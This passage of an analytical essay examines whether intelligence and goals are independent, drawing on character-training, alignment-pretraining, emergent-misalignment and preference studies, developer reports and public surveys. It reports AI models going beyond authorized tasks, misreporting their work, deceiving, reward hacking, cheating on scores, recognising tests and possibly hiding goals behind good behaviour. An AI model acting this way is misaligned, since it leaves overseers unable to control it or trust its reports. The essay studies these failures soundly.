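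Heylighen begins with an animal that bites into a bitter berry and spits it out. Natural selection would eventually have eliminated animals that ate poisonous berries, but the bitter taste makes the animal reject the berry before it is poisoned. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, Heylighen calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection. Evolution added more of them over time, from pain and fear to a sense of fairness. The bitter taste is a judgement that the berry is bad and, implicitly, a prediction that eating it will cause illness. He concludes that prediction and valuation are inseparable in practice.

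Heylighen then argues that any real-world intelligence needs something similar. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than anyone could examine, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. Because of this difficulty, known as the frame problem, an agent has to ignore almost everything. In his view, it uses values to pick out what deserves attention. A machine that judged everything by the single goal of making paperclips would have to list every obstacle to that goal, including hurricanes, termites and nesting birds, and then work out how its remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal would stop the termites but create a risk of rust.

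This is a good argument against an agent that tries to consider everything, but a paperclip maximiser doesn't have to do that. Chess programs beat the best human players after examining a minute fraction of the possible sequences of moves. They select which sequences to examine by estimating who is winning, without any concern for their opponents. A paperclip maximiser could similarly learn thousands of rules of thumb about which materials, allies and plans tend to lead to more paperclips. These rules would filter for relevance, and all of them would be instrumental. Heylighen objects that such rules often fail to carry over from one kind of problem to another, and that fixing on one goal would make a system less creative. That might make the system less efficient, perhaps severely so, but he hasn't shown that it would keep every such system below human ability.

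Two things can also occur together because of a shared origin and still be separable. Sweetness and calories go together in ripe fruit, and animals evolved a taste for sweetness because it led them to calories. But chemists have made saccharin, which is intensely sweet and has practically no calories. Similarly, evolution may have produced intelligence and human values together because our ancestors needed both, but a designer with a different starting point could produce one without the other.

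Heylighen himself makes such a separation when he says that human-like reasoning does not "in the least imply a human-like desire for power", because that desire came from competition for resources, which AI has not gone through. But people's concern for their children and companions also has an evolutionary history that AI lacks. If reasoning can exist without the desire for power, it is hard to see why it could not exist without this concern. He answers that language models (AIs trained to predict text) pick up human values from what people have written. This makes their values depend on their training and not on intelligence as such.

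If Heylighen is right that a capable mind needs many competing values, a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips might be physically impossible. A benevolent one would fit his account much better, since caring about people involves weighing their safety, freedom and happiness against one another. But his account doesn't make benevolence inevitable. He writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he attributes human wars and coups to the same dominance instinct that produces pecking orders in other social animals.

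## Training experiments: how far developers can set a model's goals

If language models pick up their values from what people have written, as Heylighen says, developers should be able to change those values by changing the text. They can test this by training several copies of the same model, each towards a different character, and comparing the copies' behaviour and abilities. Nobody can run this experiment on humans.

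Developers usually make a language model in stages. Pretraining, which takes most of the computation, teaches it to predict text from the web and other sources. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and people outside the developer can often do it too.

### Eleven characters from the same models

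Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave each of three small models eleven different characters. Some, such as the sarcastic and poetic ones, differed mainly in manner, while others differed in values. The "loving" assistant has a deep love for all living beings, the "flourishing" one puts the good of humanity above everything else, and the "misaligned" one hides malice in advice that sounds helpful.

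For each character, the team wrote about ten first-person statements. A teacher model followed these statements while answering a set of prompts, and the small model answered the same prompts without the statements. The first round of training pushed the small model towards the teacher's answers. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its new character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, which the team used for a second round of training.

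Maiya and colleagues checked the results by making each model choose between pairs of traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", from a list of about 150. The model had to adopt one of the two in its answer without saying which, and another model judged which it had chosen. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after the loving training. The same method had given three rather different models nearly the same ranking, and using it with other lists of statements produced different rankings.

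The team also measured the models' abilities before and after training, for the three characters that concern values. The table gives scores in per cent on two of the five tests, MMLU and the ARC Challenge, which are both multiple-choice tests of knowledge:

| Model and test | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 59.2 | 56.0 | 58.4 | 41.9 |
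| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ARC | 59.0 | 61.3 | 60.5 | 52.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, ARC | 59.0 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 49.3 |

On these two tests, the two benevolent characters lowered the models' scores little or not at all, and most of the changes are within the margin of error. Some effects on other tests were larger. Qwen's loving version lost seven points on a test of truthfulness and gained more than ten on another test.

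The misaligned character did worse on every row, but some of its wrong answers may be deliberate, because its statements called for plausible answers that mislead people. The scores can't distinguish a lost ability to answer correctly from a learned tendency to answer wrongly, so they don't settle whether this goal makes a model less efficient.

### What models read about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened earlier in training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), varying the text about AI in their training data. They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

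For some of the scenarios, the team had generated documents about AIs in similar situations and added them to the training text of two of the models. For the rest, it had generated none. The figures are the percentage of choices that were misaligned:

| What the model read about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
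| Ordinary text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1 per cent of the text. The fall from 40 to 6 per cent suggests that the models learned something more general than the right answers to particular scenarios. Training on documents about AIs that behaved well also worked much better than training on text that said almost nothing about AI. Many of these AIs consider doing something harmful and decide against it, so the models may have learned to recognise such temptations.

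Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about bad AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one, so a developer who had used this method to produce a bad assistant would have failed. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove.

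Across seven tests of ability, the average score fell from 49 per cent to between 45 and 47 per cent in the models trained on text about good AIs. Part of this drop could be chance, because the team had the resources to train only one model per recipe. A loss of four points on tests also does not imply a 4 per cent loss in productivity, so these figures can't be used to calculate the odds in Christiano's toy race.

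### Traits that come in bundles

Developers sometimes change far more than they meant to. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, which the team called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it affected 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

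In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The misalignment therefore seems to have come from what the examples implied about the code's writer rather than from the code itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also got it with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers but gives it no examples to copy. They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning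 it up made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns many characters during pretraining, because predicting what people write requires understanding who is writing. A character who would slip a security hole into someone's program might also suggest robbing a bank. Training can easily make insecure code more likely by strengthening that character, but this strengthens the character's other traits too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

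Two studies tried to train one trait into a model without the others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for runs that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better behaved, and found no strong examples. Nadaf identified a set of internal directions associated with reckless characters in a 14-billion-parameter model and blocked them throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour he was training.

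The security-course control looks like a better method in GPT-4o, which learned to write the insecure code without most of the misalignment, but it didn't work in Nadaf's smaller model. Versions of that model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for versions trained on the security-course data.

Some of the research may also be less reliable than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to superficial properties of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed at first to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

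The broadest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. For twelve of the datasets they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these hardly changed. For each behaviour, if r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after, the score is

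Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

This is the increase in the rate of bad behaviour after fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. A model that went from 20 to 60 per cent would score 0.5, because it rose 40 points out of a possible 80.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.565 to 0.001, with no clear relation to size. The most affected model also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. The least affected has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method may have changed too little of it to have much effect. The mix of behaviours also varied. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical results on Betley's eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

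These bundles of traits are a practical problem for a developer who wants to make one specific change, but they aren't evidence that a superintelligence couldn't have some particular combination of traits. The bundles seem to come from the characters in the training text, and different text would presumably produce different bundles.

They could also help someone who wants a kind model. In the character experiments, the loving training strengthened the traits it aimed at and also reduced others, such as arrogance. Bostrom expected simple goals like counting sand to be easier to give an AI than human-like values. The reverse may be true for a language model, since people have written a great deal about kind characters and very little about characters whose only goal is to count sand.

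### Larger models and more consistent preferences

A model can have preferences that nobody deliberately trained into it. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. It then tested whether a single utility function could account for each model's choices.

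Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the same normal probability as in Christiano's race. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. The better this formula fits a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are.

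Larger models had more coherent preferences. They were more decisive and less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing between each pair at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate for the largest models was below 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also report some unattractive preferences, including cases in which models valued themselves above humans.

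Two models could each have perfectly consistent preferences and still rank outcomes in opposite orders, so coherence doesn't imply agreement. But Mazeika and colleagues also discuss "utility convergence", in which the preferences of more capable models become more alike. This seems similar to Armstrong's Convergence. If intelligence itself made models' preferences more alike, developers would have less and less choice over those preferences as their models improved.

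A more mundane explanation is that large models are trained on much of the same web text and go through similar post-training. Comparing models of equal ability trained on different text would help tell the two explanations apart, and Tice and colleagues did this on a small scale. Their four models were the same size and had similar scores on tests of ability, but before post-training their rates of misaligned choices on the same scenarios ranged from 9 to 51 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to share the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in scenarios outside the training. So at present sizes, developers can overcome whatever makes models alike.

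Critics doubt that these preferences have much to do with what models try to achieve. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and found them just as coherent. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Similarly, a person may sincerely rank ending malaria above winning a holiday and still put far more effort into winning the holiday.

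Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied a different inconsistency, in language models' judgements about what a particular person wants. If a model estimates that someone would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, it should also estimate that £10 would make up for getting the clock instead of the lamp. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. The finding does not concern the models' own goals, but it matters for benevolence because an AI that cared about people would still serve them badly if it could not form a consistent view of what they wanted.

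### Repairing ten known failures

Emergent misalignment can be easy to undo once someone notices it. Wang and colleagues trained the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, although the model then remained more likely to write insecure code. They warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

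Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find repairs by themselves. They chose ten failures:

- Sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- Complying with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise
- Obeying instructions that someone has hidden in a document or other data
- Power seeking
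- Deception
- Hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source doesn't support
- Social bias
- Violating privacy
- Reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- Concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and used the result to choose what to try next. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over several tests, which made it hard to do well by improving on one test and neglecting the others. For example, closing 90 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another gives an ordinary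 average of 50 per cent but a geometric mean of only 30 per cent, and making no progress on one test gives a geometric mean of zero.

Chen and colleagues measured the model's mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following before and after applying each method, and disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at one of them. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents never saw. The methods they chose to try on larger models still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size.

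The agents also beat 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who proposed ideas for seven of the failures. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent. The conditions favoured the agents, whose figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing its results. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

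In the most realistic trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and some 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit of all ten. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The result is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

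Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. They note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The paper's title is more accurate than the bolder one on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, because the method works only on failures that people already know how to measure. When the agents optimised a single test instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise. The team also didn't check whether the repairs would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

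For harder problems, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. Some alignment research requires judgements that nobody can easily check, and automated research could produce a convincing case that a system is safe when it isn't. Whether a system has people's good among its final goals seems to be one of these judgements, since there is no agreed test for an agent to optimise against.

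### Is a trained character a final goal?

The main objection to all these experiments is that they measure behaviour, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about final goals. A model that chooses the kind option might care about people, or it might be playing a kind character and be ready to play a cruel one in a different context. More worryingly, it might have some other goal and behave well because it expects its trainers to alter it if it doesn't. Tice and colleagues discuss this last possibility, which they call goal guarding, and say that researchers still understand little about how goals form in language models.

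Maiya and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that their trained models were only acting. They told the models to stop any role-play and answer as their real selves, then had a classifier guess which character was speaking. The trained models were more likely to stay in character than models that had only been given a character in their instructions, which often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained model wrote the second. The trained Llama returned to its character so consistently that the classifier scored 0.95 out of 1.

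So training changes how a model behaves by default, not just how it behaves on request. But a default can be hard to change without being a goal. For example, most adults would find it very hard to lose their accent, though few of them have a goal of speaking that way.

Defenders can point to the work on models' internals. If turning one feature up or down changes a model's behaviour on many unrelated questions, that behaviour has a common cause inside the model and is not a collection of separate habits. This is a good answer to the view that training only teaches models to recite, but it doesn't show that the cause is a goal, because a feature that represents a type of character would have the same effect.

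They can also appeal to Armstrong's informal test for having a goal, since models that behave well across thousands of scenarios reach similar outcomes from many starting positions. But most of the scenarios consist of a single question and answer, and none gives a model that was only pretending a safe chance to stop. Standard tests can also miss bad behaviour. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained the right trigger.

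For a chatbot, the difference may not matter much. If it gives kind and sensible advice in practically every conversation, its users have most of what they wanted, and its developers can correct it when it goes wrong. The difference matters when nobody can correct the system any longer. It would then go on helping people if it cared about them, but not if it had behaved well only to protect another goal.

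The objection applies equally to the alarming results. Recommending a bank robbery doesn't show that a model has the goal of causing one. Anyone who dismisses the loving character as a performance should also doubt that emergent misalignment proves a malign final goal is easy to create by accident.

### Hitting the target in a more capable system

If a trained character is at least a rough version of a goal, the experiments support a modest form of value loadability, Arbital's claim that some feasible method lets builders choose the goal freely. Maiya and colleagues changed little except the list of statements and got eleven recognisably different assistants, two of them benevolent in manner and one malign. On that assumption, benevolence of this rough kind is in R, the set of goals that builders can reach, for small language models. Someone who thinks a trained character is not a goal can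 accept all the results and still say that nobody has shown which final goals are in R.

Developers who can train a model towards a goal may still not be able to do so reliably. The best of Tice and colleagues' models still chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time on the scenarios with matching documents. If each of ten important decisions carried an independent 9 per cent risk, the model would have only about a 39 per cent chance of making no misaligned choices. A developer would need a much lower error rate before trusting such a system with irreversible decisions. The model's training for aligned behaviour also didn't protect it from emergent misalignment when the team tested for that.

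Developers can reduce errors that they can see. Wang and colleagues point out that their own task was fairly easy because they already knew what the bad behaviour was and could reproduce it at will. But a problem can stay hidden. When only 5 per cent of their training examples were bad, the model still scored zero for misalignment, though its toxic-persona feature had already become more active. Looking inside a model may give an early warning, at least to someone who knows which feature to watch.

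It is hard to say how these results would carry over to a superintelligence. The emergent misalignment results show no trend with model size that could be extrapolated, and character training has been fully measured only in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The repair of Claude Opus 4.8 involved a much larger step up in ability, but the agent doing the repair was nearly as capable as the model itself. People supervising a superintelligence would be far less capable than the system they were trying to correct.

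More capable systems may also be better at recognising a test. During the work on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more likely to notice that someone was evaluating it. This is a sensible precaution with present models, but a superintelligence could probably recognise a test even if its training did nothing to encourage this.

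## Deployed systems and surveys: practice and expectation

Companies that sell AI models describe how they want the models to behave, and later publish assessments of how the models behaved. These models are far more capable than those in most training experiments, so the assessments give some idea of whether developers' methods keep working as ability grows. The assessments are weaker evidence about causes, because a company changes many things between one model and the next.

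### What developers ask for

OpenAI sets out its aims in a document called the Model Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has rebuilt it around five values: be faithful to human intent, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, facilitate human agency, and act with care. OpenAI also removed a section on loving humanity when it deleted what it called style guidance. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake, because loving humanity is not a matter of style.

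The five values are good, but a model could follow them all without having people's good among its final goals. An accountant can be honest and careful with clients, and do exactly what they ask, without caring what becomes of them. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic's stated aim therefore seems somewhat closer to benevolence. OpenAI's may be easier to check, since it is simpler to tell whether a model did what the user authorised than whether it has a good character.

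### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. It therefore fell short on two of the Spec's five values, fidelity to human intent and honesty.

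NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. This improvement might be connected to the failure, since an assistant who never gives up will be more tempted to borrow a colleague's password when their own doesn't work. The connection is speculation, but Jain did say that safety and alignment involve trade-offs.

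OpenAI's other models of 2026 show no steady trend. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, but that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that this model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work.

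These results count against the idea that every gain in ability brings better behaviour, though they can't be plotted on one graph because OpenAI did not measure exactly the same thing each time. Over the same year, OpenAI's agents accessed government websites and other systems in ways they should not have, and OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

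A leading developer can therefore make a model more capable without reliably giving it the dispositions the developer wants. This is evidence about one developer at one time, and it doesn't show that reliably instilling those dispositions is impossible. Within months, OpenAI had a more capable model that it was willing to release.

OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 good enough to release to its customers under its current safeguards. A superintelligence might need to meet a much higher standard, so the release doesn't show that OpenAI or anyone else will succeed with one. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is mildly encouraging because it shows that a company under commercial pressure can notice a bad result and act on it, though OpenAI could do this only because the problem appeared in its tests.

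### What a "low" risk rating measures

Anthropic summarizes part of its assessment of each model in an alignment risk rating. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, rates the risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes that model's rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", an earlier Anthropic model. When Anthropic later released Claude Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk "remains 'low'".

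These ratings are about harm, so they don't show that Claude has good goals or that its goals are getting slightly worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that risk is low because the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, because severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is very unlikely, and because safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it considers more likely.

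Suppose the risk is, very roughly, the product of three probabilities: that the model has bad goals, that it could act on them unnoticed, and that the safeguards then fail.

| | Bad goals | Could act unnoticed | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Model A, with more ability | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Model B | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |

Models A and B are equally risky, but only B is good evidence that builders can reliably produce the goals they want. When A becomes more capable, its risk rises fivefold, although its goals are no worse. A low risk rating is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to release a model, but a poor guide to whether the model is benevolent.

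Anthropic offers four arguments that its models do not have severe, pervasive misalignment it has failed to notice. They are based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the particular training these models received, and its alignment tests. Anthropic says each argument makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", which is weaker than its overall conclusion. Several weak arguments can together support a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If models had become good at hiding bad goals, both the tests and the experience with earlier models could be misleading.

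The report also lists limitations, including that a model's capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. This matters most when extrapolating to a superintelligence, because even a perfectly accurate assessment of every model so far would not reveal what happens after such a change.

Mowshowitz complains that the risk ratings are "ultimately" a "function of vibes", meaning that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then judges the risk without a clear rule for turning the data into a rating. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. But without such a rule, outsiders can't tell how much worse the results would have to be before the rating changed.

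### Models that recognise tests

According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), the company runs fixed tests for known risks, monitors models during training and use, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. It accepts that each approach has gaps.

One weakness of testing is that models can recognise when someone is testing them. OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that behaves well only under observation will pass the tests, so results may improve while behaviour outside the tests gets worse.

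For example, suppose 20 out of every 100 models have a serious flaw, and tests catch 16 of them. The developer releases the other 84 models, of which 4 (about 5 per cent) are flawed. Now suppose later models are better at recognising tests, so the tests catch only 4 of the 20. The developer releases 96 models, of which 16 (about 17 per cent) are flawed. The pass rate has risen from 84 to 96 per cent, which looks like progress, even though a larger share of the released models is flawed.

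### Developers who mark their own work

Nearly all the findings so far come from the companies that made the models. These companies know their models best, but they also lose money when a model fails. OpenAI accepted that loss when it shelved GPT-6.1, but this decision doesn't show how it treats borderline cases, which outsiders seldom hear about.

Outside checks are increasing. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

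The safety company Gray Swan has also launched a public tracker that compares different companies' models on 17 tests. One of them measures reward hacking, the use of loopholes to score well. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates:

| Model | Developer | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
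| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Differences in ability probably don't explain all of this. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, which suggests that a developer's training makes a large difference. Google's models did best on another test, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 94.3 per cent against an open model from Nvidia. So a developer can do well on one kind of behaviour and badly on another, although Google's best and worst results came from different models.

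This modestly supports the view that builders can influence how capable systems behave, though avoiding loopholes is very different from caring about people.

### What people expect of a clever machine

Non-specialists seem to expect that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered experiments with about 3,900 people in total. In most of the later experiments, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, then judged how moral, trustworthy and dangerous the agent would be. In one of these, with 695 participants, some read that experts had rated the agent's intelligence "extremely high" and others read "very low". Participants judged the highly intelligent agents to be more moral, whether human or artificial.

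"Moral" here could mean that an agent knows a lot about morality or that it wants to act morally. The orthogonality thesis denies only that the desire to act morally has to grow with intelligence.

Myers and Everett therefore asked about moral competence and moral motivation separately in their last three experiments. Moral competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting which actions would turn out badly, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. Moral motivation covered caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. They also told participants to understand intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve whatever goal it is working towards, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

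In the final experiment, 365 people read that a breakthrough had taken OmegaAI or Tom from very low intelligence to superintelligence, and said how much they thought each trait would change as a result. The table shows the average expected increase divided by the standard deviation of the answers:

| Trait | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
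| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Participants expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These expectations are consistent if, as Myers and Everett suggest, people see a cleverer agent as more able to do harm but less inclined to. Results on danger varied between the experiments, though, and in one, participants expected the AI to become slightly less dangerous.

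In an earlier experiment, 362 participants rated the agent before and after a similar breakthrough. On the same kind of measure, ratings of moral motivation rose by 1.07 for the AI and 0.56 for the human. Myers and Everett find this remarkable because there is more reason to link intelligence with morality in humans, who depend on cooperation. This difference did not appear in the final experiment.

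The evidence is limited because all the participants were in the UK and were reacting to short descriptions of imaginary agents. One of the three questions about motivation asked how fair and unbiased the agent would be, which some may have taken partly as a question about skill. Myers and Everett also cite earlier research in which people associated superhuman mental ability with immorality when humans gained it through neurotechnology, so the effect may depend on where the intelligence comes from.

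Myers and Everett describe their participants as resisting orthogonality. This is slightly misleading, because the participants said what they expected, not what they thought was possible. Myers and Everett recognise that their participants may not reject the thesis entirely, and that its truth doesn't depend on what the public believes.

The participants might be roughly right about current AIs. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this to developers' safety training and not to intelligence itself, so someone who relies on the pattern could be badly wrong about a capable model without that training.

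### What opinion can establish

People who know the thesis well can also disagree about what it claims. In the first of the two small polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, most respondents took it to deny any real link between intelligence and goals. In the second, most took it to be about theoretical possibility. Soon after the second poll opened, someone commented that the claim of no statistical relationship was clearly false, which may have discouraged others from choosing that answer. The person who ran the polls could give only a wide range, guessing that between 20 and 80 per cent of effective altruists familiar with the thesis believe it says intelligence and goals are independent.

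Polls like these show how people understand the thesis, but opinion can't establish any of the three kinds of possibility. Whether a description contains a contradiction doesn't depend on how many people accept it. In the 1890s some excellent logicians thought that every property defines a set, until Bertrand Russell showed that this leads to a contradiction. The laws of physics and the amount of matter in the universe don't depend on opinion either.

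Practical possibility is less clear-cut. People who work on AI alignment know which methods have failed and which look promising, so their opinions are evidence about whether builders could succeed. But those opinions can't settle the question, because experts can be wrong, as Fermi was about nuclear power, and nobody yet has experience aligning a superintelligence.

Surveys of experts can also fail to separate feasibility from effort. Two researchers might both give a 70 per cent chance that the first superintelligence will be good for people, and a survey that asked only for that figure would record the same answer from both. One might think that developers have a 95 per cent chance of success if they try properly, but only about a 74 per cent chance of trying. The other might be sure that they will try, and give them a 70 per cent chance of success. On Brennan and Southwood's definition,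 feasibility depends on the chance of success if people try, so the first researcher thinks a good superintelligence is much more feasible than the second does.

People's beliefs can nevertheless affect what gets built. Myers and Everett worry that if people think AI becomes safer simply by becoming smarter, they will be less inclined to demand the safety work that makes current models behave well. Developers would then be under less pressure to do that work, and those who did it could lose customers to rivals who didn't.
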